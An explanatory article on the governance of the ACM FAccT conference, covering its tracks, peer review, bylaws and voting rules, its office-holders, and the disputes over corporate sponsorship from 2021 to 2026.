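# How ACM FAccT is governed: its committees, chairs, tracks and paper review

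## Aims and disciplinary tracks, 2018 to 2022

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT) is a yearly academic conference on the social effects of computing systems, especially those that make or inform decisions about people. Computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers present research there, alongside practitioners from companies, governments and civil society. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, publishes the papers. Much of the work concerns machine learning, which uses methods that derive a program's rules from data, and the harm such programs can do when they help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail.

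The conference grew out of several workshops. One, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, had met for more than four years, and others covered recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. In February 2018 these groups came together for two days at New York University's law school under the name FAT*. In its press release for the event, ACM FAccT (2018) announced more than 450 attendees, six tutorials and 17 papers selected by a committee of 46. In *CFP*, an email inviting papers for the next edition, Ekstrand put the acceptance rate at 25%, which implies about 70 submissions. The committee gave only two best-paper awards, both for technical contributions, one of them "with an interdisciplinary lens".

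The first proceedings, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), appeared in PMLR, a machine learning series. In 2019 the conference affiliated with ACM, according to a historical note by ACM FAccT, and its papers moved to ACM's digital library. The conference kept its old name until the Barcelona meeting of January 2020. The organisers had announced a year earlier that they would change it, and they chose FAccT after asking the community for suggestions and vetting the candidates. In ACM FAccT's FAQ they say the change was "to support greater inclusion" but do not elaborate.

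### Conference papers and journal papers

Most of the conference's later design choices result from differences in how disciplines publish. Computer scientists usually treat a paper in a selective conference's proceedings as the final publication. Lawyers and many social scientists publish in journals and take a paper to a conference mainly to get comments on it. ACM FAccT's 2020 review guide reflected this difference. Reviewers had to score each paper against a "top tier" venue in their own discipline, which meant leading conferences or top journals in computer science, but only international peer-reviewed journals in law, the social sciences and the humanities.

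Journals are often unwilling to take a paper that has already appeared in full elsewhere, so publishing at FAccT could keep a legal scholar from publishing the same paper in a journal that counts in their own field. Since 2018 the conference has therefore let authors choose between archival and non-archival publication. An archival paper appears in full in the proceedings. A non-archival paper goes through the same review and is presented in the same way, but only its abstract appears, so the author can still send the full text to a journal. Reviewers do not learn which option the author has picked. Most authors choose archival publication. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected all 224 papers from the first four proceedings and found that 186 appeared in full and 38, or 17%, appeared only as abstracts.

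The non-archival option deals with double publication but doesn't change the form the work must take. In 2020 every paper had to fit in ten pages, roughly 8,000 words, and reviewers had to judge it within a few months. Under the guide, reviewers were generally supposed to vote against a paper that needed significant revision, whereas a journal editor would commonly send it back for another round. The Program Chairs, who run one year's review, could make an exception for a very small number of excellent papers by assigning each to a "shepherd" who would supervise the changes.

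Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. An Area Chair, a senior researcher in charge of several papers, oversees each paper's reviews, leads the reviewers' discussion and recommends a decision. The Program Chairs then make the final selection. According to ACM FAccT's FAQ, they consider the programme's capacity and "disciplinary mix" as well as the recommendations. This gives a handful of people some room to adjust the balance between fields after the reviewers have finished.

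### The Strategic Plan

A short Strategic Plan, ACM FAccT (2019), sets out the conference's aims. The Executive Committee, which manages the conference from year to year, agreed to it on 15 January 2019. The larger Steering Committee ratified it on 31 January, the last day of the Atlanta conference.

The plan has eight goals. The conference should be a top-tier publication venue. It should be interdisciplinary but "focused on computing systems", and equally welcoming to computer scientists and people from the other disciplines the subject needs. It should stay open-minded about topics without losing focus, lead on diversity and inclusion, keep its governance independent, and grow only as fast as quality and cohesion allow. Its members should be modest because the issues they study are serious. The conference and the rest of computer science should engage with each other's work. The committee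 recognised that some of these goals conflict. It listed discipline alongside ethnicity, income and geography among the kinds of diversity it wanted, and warned that improving one might reduce another.

The third goal defines the scope of the subject. The "topical core" is work that tries to explain and reduce the "sociotechnical problems" that come with using computers to make decisions, meaning problems that arise from a technology together with the people and institutions around it. The committee called its approach a big tent, which means reading each term in the core as broadly as possible. The systems may do direct harm, such as refusing someone a benefit, or very indirect harm through the way they represent a group. The methods may be theoretical, practical, quantitative or qualitative, or may involve building things.

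The plan excludes work without "deep engagement with the social component of problems" and work on "purely hypothetical sociotechnical problems". The first exclusion probably affects computer scientists most. On a plain reading, a proof that an algorithm meets a formal definition of fairness is not enough unless the paper connects it with the people whom the algorithm sorts. The second applies to anyone, engineer or lawyer, who writes about systems that nobody has built. Its strictness depends on another phrase in the plan, that problems be "realistic over the near-term", but the plan does not define the near term. A topic can therefore become eligible as technology advances, without any change to the text. The plan also gives no test for "deep", so in practice reviewers and chairs have to decide how to apply both exclusions paper by paper.

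The committee promised to revisit the goals at least every five years, so the deadline was January 2024. There is no public sign that it did so. A copy of the plan from April 2024 lists only one revision, made on 25 January 2020, which just replaced the old name with the new one. In October 2024, ACM FAccT's *Announcing the FAccT 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) still appealed to the "big tent" when it lengthened the call's list of subjects. The committee may have discussed the goals without changing them, which would not show in the plan's text.

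### From tracks to areas of interest

The plan did not specify how a conference with so many kinds of members should sort its papers, and the Program Chairs changed the system for every edition up to 2022. The heading authors choose for a paper largely determines who reviews it.

| Edition | Headings for submissions | Headings mainly for law, social science and the humanities |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, New York | 6 topics | Law, Policy, and Social Science |
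| 2019, Atlanta | 8 tracks | Law, Policy, and Humanistic/Critical Analysis |
| 2020, Barcelona | 5 tracks | Law; Social Sciences and Humanities |
| 2021, online | 10 areas of interest | Law and Policy; Humanistic theory and critique; Social and organizational processes |
| 2022, Seoul and online | 10 areas of interest | Law; Policy; Historical and Cultural Critiques; Philosophy; Social Sciences |

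At first, the headings in ACM FAccT's calls for papers mostly followed the subfields of computer science. The 2018 call had separate topics for theory, databases and visualisation, but only one for law, policy and social science. The 2019 call was similar, with one of its eight tracks dedicated to legal, policy and humanistic work. Two of the 23 track chairs ACM FAccT lists for that year chaired this track. A sociologist with interview data could also submit under Empirical Studies, so social science had somewhat more room than the one dedicated track.

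The chairs changed this in ACM FAccT's 2020 call, which put all of computer science in one track, law in a second, and the social sciences and humanities in a third. A fourth track covered practice and experience (deployed systems, audits, activism), and a fifth covered education. In *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, an email to internet researchers, Ganesh (2019), a member of the new social sciences and humanities committee, described FAT* until then as "Primarily a Computer Science + Law conference". Ganesh wrote that it was changing in response to scholars who held that fairness takes more than "a computational tweak", but conceded that people in the social sciences and humanities who looked at earlier papers might feel the conference was not for them. ACM FAT* counted almost 300 submissions that year, about four times the figure for 2018.

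Separate tracks risked leaving each discipline to review only its own papers, which the 2020 chairs tried to prevent with an extra review. Three reviewers from the paper's own discipline judged it first. If they scored it highly enough, the Track Chair sent it to a fourth reviewer from a different discipline, who considered what the paper assumed or implied about that other field and did not assess its method. The fourth reviewer joined the discussion but had no vote. In ACM FAccT's review guide, the chairs called these reviews "pivotal", which seems overstated, because the fourth reviewer could help improve a paper but could not save one that the three specialists had turned down. The guide also said that law papers had to be accessible to computer scientists, if necessary at the expense of legal technicalities, but it had no matching instruction for computer scientists to write for lawyers.

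The same chairs ruled out survey and position papers and suggested proposing a tutorial instead. Arguing for a position is an ordinary form of research for many philosophers and legal scholars, so the rule was poorly suited to the new tracks.

Critics did get another outlet that year, a programme of sessions called CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency). Its co-chairs modelled it on a 2018 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Their first call, reprinted in the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch's *CRAFT*, invited journalists, advocates, organisers, artists and public authorities as well as academics to propose workshops, debates, exhibitions or site visits. CRAFT was meant for "contributions that challenge", while tutorials were meant to inform. Two reviewers judged each proposal, one from its own theme and one from outside it, and unlike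 paper reviewers they knew who had written it. For 2021 the co-chairs added activism and spirituality to the list of backgrounds, and ACM FAccT's 2021 CRAFT call offered a small budget that could be used to pay speakers.

In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020), a data scientist who had attended every edition, liked that CRAFT sessions had more room for conversation than the main programme, for instance on when engineers should refuse to build a system at all. Paper talks lasted eight minutes, and some computer scientists filled theirs with equations that part of the audience could not follow. CRAFT sessions do not produce papers in the proceedings, though the 2020 co-chairs planned reports of at most 1,000 words and possibly a special issue. CRAFT let a wider range of people speak at the conference but did not change the rules for its published research.

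For 2021, a new team of Program Chairs abolished the tracks. Authors now tagged a paper with one or more of ten areas, and Area Chairs replaced track chairs. The 2021 call does not directly explain the change. The closest it comes is a description of FAccT as "an ACM conference about computing" where many disciplines meet, followed by a promise that, "to this end", experts on the topic from a wide range of disciplines will review each paper. On that view, a paper about predictive policing needs reviewers who know the subject, and whether they are sociologists or statisticians matters less. The call no longer provided for a separate cross-disciplinary review, and position papers were in scope again.

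The 2021 chairs also wrote of a "worldwide reckoning with racism" and asked for work on how algorithmic systems develop in relation to it. They carried this into the 2021 review form, which required reviewers to address whether the people affected had contributed to the research and whether the authors had considered who was most likely to suffer from it. Reviewers also now scored papers against "venues I highly respect" instead of "top tier" venues.

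The next year's chairs kept ten areas but matched them more closely to university departments. They separated law from policy, gave philosophy its own heading, and removed the headings for education and community-based approaches. Again, they did not explain the new headings. In ACM FAccT's 2022 call, the criteria for a paper became "the usual scholarly criteria" of its chosen area, and authors from journal-based fields had to submit work good enough for a journal, though it could be shorter. These changes returned some authority over standards to the disciplines without restoring the old divisions between them.

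### What the first four years produced

At the 2022 conference, Laufer and colleagues presented a study of the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021. They labelled each paper by hand with its topics, methods and datasets. They also ran a topic model on the full-length papers. This statistical technique finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each paper as a mixture of those groups. Finally, they mapped the papers' citations to find clusters of work that cite one another heavily.

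The three methods agree fairly well. Laufer and colleagues hand-labelled 69% of papers as about fairness, and 26% each as about accountability and transparency (a paper could carry several labels). They classed 61% as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10% as law. Machine learning and four separate fairness topics outweighed all others in the topic model, and one of the largest citation clusters combined machine learning and fairness. Most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few with whether a procedure was fair. Accountability papers tended to cover audits and industry standards, and rarely regulation. The papers also drew on a narrow range of evidence. Of the 224 papers, 75 used an off-the-shelf dataset, and three public datasets were used most often. Only 23 papers used original empirical data.

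These figures cover only published papers. Without the rejected papers, they cannot show whether machine learning dominated because reviewers preferred it or because most submitters worked on it. The hand labels also depend on the judgement of five researchers who say they began with the conviction that FAccT needed more variety in its topics and politics. The topic model and the citation map offer some protection against that influence, since their results agree with the hand labels.

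The survey is much weaker evidence. The team emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied, a response rate of 6.5%. Even a random sample of 60 would typically have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and this sample was not random. People with a grievance or a strong attachment are more likely to answer. The mailing list did not cover authors whose papers the conference had rejected, who might have had the most to say about peer review. Three quarters of respondents had a science or engineering background, and none called themselves conservative or libertarian. The answers are therefore useful for identifying complaints, but they can't reliably show how common those complaints were.

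With that caution, respondents rated the conference more highly than its reviewing. They gave an average of 3.95 out of 5 for how far it had exposed members to ideas from other disciplines, and 3.11 for how the mix of reviewers' backgrounds had affected the quality of review. The second score is too close to the midpoint to show a clear opinion either way. In written comments, they complained that reviewers often came from the wrong field and that the organisers were curating the programme instead of accepting all sound work within scope. Some also worried about industry influence. Several wanted clearer standards, training for new reviewers, and some disclosure of the expertise of a paper's reviewers.

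Respondents repeatedly proposed separating tracks and reviewer pools by expertise, much as the 2020 chairs had done. Another respondent objected that this would create "silos" and that FAccT should rise above the standards of single disciplines. The publication record gives this objection some support. Laufer and colleagues found that legal, social-scientific and ethical work had grown over the four years, and that 2021, the first edition without tracks, contributed most to its overall share. But the chairs also readmitted position papers that year and asked for work on racism and injustice, so it is hard to say how much of the growth, if any, was related to the tracks.

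## The committees and chairs under the bylaws, 2020 to 2026

Under the bylaws (FAccT, 2020), each year's Program Chairs write the call for papers, so the chairs who abolished the tracks for 2021 did not need a vote from any committee. The bylaws also determine who appoints the Program Chairs, who picks the host city and who can change the conference's aims.

The Steering Committee ratified the bylaws on 8 January 2020 and has amended them three times, not counting the change of name. In October 2021 it allowed more members. In July 2022 it removed the limits on its size, which had been 25 to 40 people, and lengthened Executive Committee terms from two years to three. Most of the October 2023 amendments concern sponsors and conflicts of interest, but under one of them, anyone who joins the Executive Committee now gives up their seat on the Steering Committee and can attend its meetings but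 not vote.

### The two committees

The bylaws define the Executive Committee as holding decision power like an executive board, and the Steering Committee as "analogous to an advisory board". The second comparison is a little misleading because advisory boards usually cannot block anything, while the Steering Committee has binding votes on the bylaws, on bids to host the conference and on at least some Executive Committee seats. On most other matters, its members only advise. In an old call for nominations, ACM FAccT told candidates that the job would take little time and would mainly involve occasional requests for feedback and votes on governance.

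FAccT listed 38 Steering Committee members in August 2026. Anyone in the community can nominate a candidate, including themselves. A subcommittee of three to five Steering Committee members and one or two Executive Committee members chooses from the nominees and writes down its reasons. The Executive Committee must approve these reasons before the new members hear of their selection. A term lasts two years. Most people serve two terms in a row, then normally have to wait two years before returning. The Executive Committee can ask inactive members to leave after their first term, or sooner in extreme cases. General Chairs, Program Chairs, and Diversity and Inclusion Chairs join the Steering Committee automatically.

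The Executive Committee has seven to nine members. Most are former chairs, and two or three are at-large members from the Steering Committee. The Executive Committee can also add ad hoc members to meet a specific need. Each member serves a single three-year term, but if half or more of the terms would end together, the committee can vote to extend members' terms by a year at a time.

Every year the Executive Committee invites at least one of that year's chairs to join it. The bylaws are unclear about whether the Steering Committee votes on these chairs. They list approving all new Executive Committee members among the Steering Committee's responsibilities, but the article on appointments provides for a vote only on at-large and ad hoc nominees. If that article is the complete rule, the Executive Committee fills most of its seats without a Steering Committee vote. Under either reading, the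 Executive Committee chooses the nominees, so the Steering Committee can reject a candidate but cannot substitute its own. The bylaws have no procedure for removing Executive Committee members.

| Decision | Who makes it | Vote required |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the bylaws | Steering Committee | Two-thirds of those voting, with at least half of members voting |
| Fill an at-large or ad hoc seat on the Executive Committee | Steering Committee, from the Executive Committee's nominees | Half of those voting, with at least half of members voting |
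| Choose General Chairs and location | Steering Committee approves bids, then the Executive Committee picks one | Most votes of any bid, or at least half of those voting |
| Choose Program Chairs | Executive Committee, General Chairs, and Diversity and Inclusion Chairs | None specified |
| Write the call for papers | Program Chairs | None |
| Amend the Strategic Plan | Executive Committee, after consulting the Steering Committee | Two-thirds of the Executive Committee |
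| Remove a chair | Executive Committee | Two-thirds of the Executive Committee |

A bylaw change is valid only if at least 19 of the committee's 38 members vote on it, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. With 19 voting, 13 members, about a third of the committee, can change the bylaws, whereas 26 must agree if everyone votes. The turnout rule also means that an opponent can sometimes defeat a change by not voting. If 13 members are in favour and six against, the change passes, but if one of the six doesn't vote, turnout falls to 18 and the change fails.

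### General Chairs, location and dates

The General Chairs organise one year's conference. They file the paperwork with ACM, draft the budget, book the venue and recruit staff. The Executive Committee starts the selection about two years ahead by inviting people to bid. Each bid must include a location. The bylaws encourage people to bid in pairs and to host the conference where they live, but do not require either.

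The Executive Committee presents the bids to the Steering Committee at its annual meeting or soon afterwards. It also has to remind members of the Strategic Plan's goals, because a location affects who can get a visa and who can afford the trip. Members vote on each bid separately. The bid with the most votes in favour passes, and so does any other bid that at least half of the voters support. The Executive Committee then picks one of the bids that passed.

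Suppose 30 members vote on three bids, and each member can support several. If the bids receive 20, 16 and 9 votes, the first two pass and the third fails, because half of 30 is 15. The Executive Committee can then choose the bid with 16 votes over the one with 20. If the bids instead receive 12, 9 and 7 votes, only the first passes, even though most voters did not support it.

The rule guarantees a host every year and often provides a backup in case the winners drop out. But the more bids the Steering Committee approves, the more choice the Executive Committee has. The Steering Committee makes the final choice only when a single bid passes. Unlike a bylaw change, the vote on bids has no minimum turnout.

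FAccT (2025) announced Montréal as the 2026 location on 30 June 2025, about a year ahead, with Su Lin Blodgett and Zeerak Talat as General Chairs. The vote may have taken place well before the announcement. Robert Soden later became the third General Chair, which the bylaws permit if the Executive Committee approves.

General Chairs set the conference dates in consultation with the Executive Committee, and must weigh continuity with past years against clashes with related events. In October 2025, ACM FAccT's call for papers still gave the 2026 dates only as June. On FAccT's page about the dates, the General Chairs explained that Québec's national holiday on 24 June and Canada Day on 1 July both fell on a Wednesday, and that a July conference would have competed with other large conferences. After consulting the Executive Committee, other chairs and local contacts, they chose 27 to 30 June,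 which included a weekend. They later moved the conference to 25 to 28 June because a cheaper and more suitable venue was available. They acknowledged that the change would come as a surprise, but it left more money for travel grants and registration waivers.

### Program Chairs

The Executive Committee, the General Chairs, and the Diversity and Inclusion Chairs jointly choose the Program Chairs about a year before the conference. The Steering Committee has no vote, although an older FAccT page lists approving "key personnel" as one of its roles. The bylaws do not require an open call for Program Chairs. For 2026, FAccT invited volunteers for 14 roles, from running CRAFT to maintaining the website, but not for Program Chair.

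The Program Chairs have "full autonomy" over the call for papers as long as review is double-blind and has a way to deal with conflicts of interest. They can organise their reviewers as they like, but must work with the Diversity and Inclusion Chairs to choose them. They can also create extra tracks, such as tutorials, after consulting the other chairs. For the 2026 review, the Program Chairs introduced a revise-and-resubmit stage, a compulsory statement on the use of generative AI, and a new submission platform (FAccT, 2026).

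Their decisions on individual papers are final under the 2027 author guide, FAccT (2026), though authors can report suspected misconduct to the same chairs. The Executive Committee does not hear appeals, and under the bylaws its members should avoid serving as reviewers or track chairs "as much as possible".

The Program Chairs have less freedom over the format of the event. They must agree with the General Chairs, the Diversity and Inclusion Chairs and the Executive Committee on how many days it lasts, how many sessions run in parallel and whom to invite as keynote speakers. These choices affect how many papers the conference has room for, so the Executive Committee has some indirect influence over how selective the conference is.

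The Executive Committee can remove a Program Chair by a two-thirds vote (six votes on a committee of eight) if the chair's involvement "imperils the conference" or the chair is failing to do the job. Writing a call that the committee dislikes does not obviously meet either condition. The committee probably has more influence over the chairs through its part in appointing them than through its power to remove them.

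Program Chairs may submit papers to their own conference, but no paper may have all of them as authors, so that someone independent can oversee its review. Papers by any General, Program, Sponsorship, or Diversity and Inclusion Chair cannot win awards.

### Control of scope

The Strategic Plan defines the conference's subject, and the Executive Committee can change the plan by a two-thirds vote. It must first show any significant change to the Steering Committee and allow time for comments, but it does not have to follow them. Six Executive Committee members could therefore redefine the subject, while even a minor bylaw change needs at least 13 votes from the Steering Committee at its present size. The Steering Committee ratified the original plan in 2019, so the bylaws gave it less say over later versions than over the first.

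On its governing documents page, FAccT calls the plan "aspirational" and says it is not a governance document. That is hard to reconcile with the bylaws, which require chairs to follow the plan when they choose reviewers, speakers and locations. But no one is specifically assigned to check a call for papers against the plan, and the Program Chairs don't need approval for the call's wording. The Executive Committee has not changed the plan's definition of the subject, so it is the Program Chairs who have adjusted the conference's scope.

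So far the chairs have used this freedom within the plan's terms. On FAccT's blog, the 2025 chairs called reinforcing the big tent their main goal. FAccT's 2027 call repeats the plan's two exclusions almost word for word, including the one for "purely hypothetical" work. It also welcomes research on people's experiences of "real or envisioned" systems and lists foresight studies among its topics. That exclusion and these topics can be compatible, since a researcher can interview real people about a system that nobody has built. But the chairs had to decide that such work is not purely hypothetical, and another team could have decided otherwise.

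Ordinary attendees have no vote on any of this. They can nominate themselves for the Steering Committee, bid to host, or speak at the yearly town hall, where the Executive Committee is supposed to take comments on the plan. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) collected opinions another way for *Taking Stock at FAccT*. At a CRAFT session in June 2025, six participants wrote 33 statements about what the conference is and should be. The researchers put these on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own, and 128 people had voted by 1 August.

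Most voters passed on the statement that FAccT does well at carrying out requests from previous years, neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Dudy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many felt unable to judge, which would be a problem for a committee whose duties include telling the community what it does. But some of those who passed may have been new to the conference, and the voters were self-selected and equal in number to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel. The researchers agreed with FAccT's leaders that the result should be a report and sent them a draft. Because they had organised the project independently, they could not promise participants that anyone would act on it.

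### Office-holders in 2026 and 2027

FAccT's community agreements for the Montréal conference name the Executive Committee, and FAccT's committee page names the other chairs.

| Office | Holders |
|---|---|
| Executive Committee, June 2026 | Maria Antoniak (University of Colorado Boulder), Asia Biega (Max Planck Institute), Sarah Brown (University of Rhode Island), Sorelle Friedler (Haverford College), Orestis Papakyriakopoulos (Technical University of Munich), Piotr Sapiezynski (Technical University of Denmark and Northeastern University), Jenn Wortman Vaughan (Microsoft Research), Meg Young (Data & Society) |
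| General Chairs, 2026 | Su Lin Blodgett (Mila), Robert Soden (University of Toronto), Zeerak Talat (University of Edinburgh) |
| Program Chairs, 2026 | Michele Gilman (University of Baltimore), Michael Madaio (Google), Luke Stark (Western University), Julia Stoyanovich (Columbia University) |
| Strategy Chairs, 2026 | Tina M. Park (Upturn), Emnet Tafesse (Data & Society) |
| Program Chairs, 2027 | Remi Denton (Google Research), David Leslie (Queen Mary University of London), Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux (University of St. Gallen), Isabel Valera (Saarland University) |

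Both teams of Program Chairs include a legal scholar, a computer scientist and a Google employee. The Executive Committee is less varied, with members mostly in computing and information science and none who appears to hold a post in law or philosophy. The committee listed on FAccT (2022)'s disclosure page included a law professor, Aziz Huq, and a philosopher, Seth Lazar. The bylaws call for diversity of discipline but acknowledge that a committee this small may not achieve it. They also effectively limit the Executive Committee to one company employee, currently Wortman Vaughan, but set no such limit for Program Chairs.

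At least two critics of the conference have joined its committees. Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft criticized company influence in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). Krafft is now on the Steering Committee.

In several places, practice or the website differs from the bylaws. FAccT's organisation page still lists two-year terms for the Executive Committee, four years after the amendment changed their length. The text is probably out of date, since Maria De-Arteaga, whose term ended in June 2025, served for three years. The same page lists Friedler and Brown as former members, although both were on the committee in June 2026. ACM FAccT also listed Friedler on the first Executive Committee in 2019. They may have returned as ad hoc members, but FAccT does not say. Antoniak appears in the 2026 lists as both an Executive Committee member and an Area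 Chair, a combination the bylaws discourage but do not forbid. The disclosure page, which should cover all current members, is still headed "April 2022" and includes only Young from the 2026 committee.

The change from Diversity and Inclusion Chairs to Strategy Chairs may matter more. FAccT still used the title "Diversity, Equity and Inclusion" for the 2025 conference, and the call for 2026 volunteers mentioned "DEI" chairs. None of these pages explains why the title changed or whether the job changed with it. The bylaws still use the old name and give its holders a part in choosing Program Chairs and an automatic seat on the Steering Committee. Neither Park nor Tafesse was on the Steering Committee's list in August 2026, so the automatic seat does not seem to have passed to the Strategy Chairs.

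The call for the 2027 conference gives its dates, 21 to 24 June, but not its General Chairs or location. According to the Steering Committee's list, eight people joined the committee on 29 June 2026, the day after the Montréal conference ended. Four are the 2027 Program Chairs. The others are Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan, Yacine Jernite of the company Hugging Face, João Gama of the University of Porto and Pedro Abreu of the University of Coimbra. General Chairs join automatically, so some of these four may be the 2027 General Chairs, and the two Portuguese affiliations would fit a conference in Portugal. This evidence is weak because the four could also have joined through ordinary nominations.

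Half of the Steering Committee's 38 listed terms end in 2027, all of them held by people who joined in 2023. Of the 19 members who joined later, at least 15 are General or Program Chairs of the 2025, 2026 or 2027 conference, and 11 of those are Program Chairs, whom the Executive Committee helped to choose. Unless the Steering Committee recruits more members through open nominations, people who got their seats partly through the Executive Committee will hold most of the votes on the Executive Committee's nominees. If nobody replaced the 19 members who are due to leave, ten members would be enough for a valid vote on the bylaws, and seven of them could change the bylaws.

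## Disputes over sponsors and public statements, 2021 to 2026

The bylaws settle who makes decisions inside the conference, but FAccT also depends on sponsors, who pay for much of it, and on ACM, which has to approve it every year. The Strategic Plan's fifth goal is to stay independent and "not beholden to anyone". Since 2021, members have argued over whether company money threatens that goal. In 2024, ACM used its power of approval to make the Executive Committee take down a statement about Gaza.

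### Google's suspension and the charge of corporate capture

In March 2021 the Executive Committee suspended Google as a sponsor of that year's conference. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the conference, in December 2020, after disputes that included one over a paper on the dangers of large language models. FAccT was about to publish that paper when it suspended Google. In February Google had also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Gebru. In VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, Michael Ekstrand, one of two sponsorship co-chairs, said that sponsorship by Google would not serve the community and would "impede the Strategic Plan". He did not mention the firings, but the timing leaves little doubt that they were the reason, and Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into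 CS conference funding* described the suspension as a protest against them. Google said, in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit*, that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

DeepMind, another Google company, remained a sponsor despite the suspension. According to FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for 2021, the other sponsorship co-chair, Bendert Zevenbergen, worked at Google.

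In December 2021, 19 scholars wrote privately to the Executive Committee about the conference's direction. Among other things, they objected that authors did not have to disclose their funding and that companies were paying for, and helping to write, audits of their own products. Three of the 19, Young and colleagues, then made the case publicly in a paper at the 2022 conference. They argued that companies gain a reputation for ethics by taking part in FAccT, and that the conference's design helps them. The proceedings present company-funded studies and critical research as equivalent in kind and authority, so critics who publish there lend credibility to studies they would not endorse. People with direct experience of harm from these systems mostly appear in CRAFT, which is separate from the main programme.

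Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited a hiring tool sold by Pymetrics. The tool scores job applicants by how closely their results on a set of tasks resemble those of an employer's successful staff. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and seven co-authors tested it against a US guideline on discrimination, under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women must pass. The tool met this standard. But Pymetrics had funded the Northeastern team and set the audit's scope, and four of the eight authors were its employees, including its chief executive. Wilson was also on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

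In the published version, the auditors disclosed the company's role and wrote that it had not altered their methods or results. Reviewers probably knew less, because double-blind review hid the auditors' names and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures during review. FAccT cites double-blind review as one of its protections against sponsors' influence, but in this case it hid a conflict of interest from the reviewers.

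Some of the argument is weaker. Young and colleagues say Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance to market its tool as "independently audited", but the company page they cite is dated May 2020, so Pymetrics was already advertising the audit before the 2021 conference. Their view that the team would probably not have submitted an unfavourable result is a guess, although it fits the medical research they cite, in which company-funded drug studies tended to favour the funder's product even when the methods were sound. A single paper also can't show how often the conference lets such conflicts through.

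The example also concerns research funding rather than conference funding. Pymetrics was not among the 2021 sponsors that Young and colleagues list, so a ban on company sponsors would not have kept the paper out. As evidence about the conference itself, they report that technology companies employed at least nine Steering Committee members and at least one Executive Committee member, and paid for receptions. Facebook hosted one at a Barcelona restaurant in 2020. That year, Google's AI ethics team rented the venue for a fair of activist magazines, which Young and colleagues consider the conference's most successful event for activists so far.

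They proposed three changes. The first was for ACM to keep a registry of research funding across the whole field, so that disclosure would not depend on each author's honesty and knowledge. The second was to make advocates and activists a much larger share of the conference, perhaps a majority, and to have the organisers pay focus groups of them to say what would make attending worthwhile. The third was to air disagreement publicly through formal debates and to make CRAFT part of the main conference. For the third, they drew on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that a false consensus always excludes someone.

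FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures for authors in 2022, while the paper was in press. In 2026 FAccT still described CRAFT as "a dedicated track".

### The case for sponsorship

The Steering Committee gained a vote on sponsors for 2022. FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits* set out a short-term voting procedure and promised a working group to review the policy for later years. The committee voted to reject Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, but DeepMind became one of the largest sponsors.

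The Executive Committee asked the working group to consider whether the conference should take money only from foundations. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) reported that July in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*. Solon Barocas, who works at Microsoft Research, declared a conflict of interest. As instructed, the two limited their recommendations to sponsorship of the conference, so papers like the Pymetrics audit fell outside their remit.

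According to the published accounts for 2022, sponsors gave $365,000, registration fees brought in $187,000, and ACM added a one-off $223,000. Companies provided 71% of the sponsorship. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. The conference spent $786,500.

Barocas and Hildebrandt calculated that without sponsors, fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of essential costs. The items they call essential add up to $336,500, not the $386,500 they give, so the gap was closer to $150,000. ACM's grant could have covered that gap that year but was due to expire.

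Companies gave $260,000 in total, almost as much as the $270,000 FAccT spent on travel and accessibility grants, a scheme for diversity scholars and a community keynote. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsorship also subsidises registration for PhD students, scholars from developing countries and members of civil society organisations. This is a difficulty for the critics, because company money pays for some of the access they want to widen.

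Barocas and Hildebrandt also doubted that foundations are much more independent. Many hold fortunes made in industry and invest in the companies FAccT might avoid, and their grants might otherwise go to civil society groups with fewer sources of money. They compared company sponsorship to a tax on the businesses that cause many of the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is not very convincing, because companies choose whether to pay and get something in return. A sponsor that pays $75,000 currently gets thanks from the stage, a sign at the venue, a large logo on the website, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

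FAccT accepts only unrestricted money, so sponsors cannot earmark it for a purpose or influence the programme. This policy prevents direct control but offers less protection against what Barocas and Hildebrandt called "vulnerability to coercion", the difficulty of refusing a sponsor's demands when the conference needs the money.

They thought the votes against Google and Meta showed that members might reject whichever company had recently been in the news while accepting others that behaved similarly. They still decided against detailed criteria for choosing sponsors, because they knew of no conference that had written workable ones and expected endless arguments over interpretation. A sponsor that passed a formal test could also present its acceptance as an endorsement. They recommended a disclaimer instead, which FAccT adopted.

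### The rules of October 2023

The Steering Committee approved bylaw amendments in October 2023 that adopted many of the 22 recommendations but left out several of the stricter ones.

| Recommended by Barocas and Hildebrandt | Current rule |
|---|---|
| No sponsor gives more than 20% of sponsorship | Sponsorship Chairs should "aim" for this |
| Quotas for the shares from industry, foundations, government and universities | None |
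| Publish spending, and income from each sponsor | Both should appear online |
| At most one Executive Committee member from any organisation, and one from industry | Adopted as a bar on new appointments |
| At most two Steering Committee members from any organisation | None |
| Steering Committee members disclose their funding and interests | Required |
| Members with ties to a sponsor or its competitors do not vote on it | None in the bylaws or the sponsorship policy |

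The 20% target would have made almost no difference in 2022, when each of the four largest sponsors gave 20.5%. It also applies only to individual sponsors, so five companies giving 20% each would meet it. The quotas could have reduced companies' combined share. Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted that share to fall below half eventually, but were unsure this was possible.

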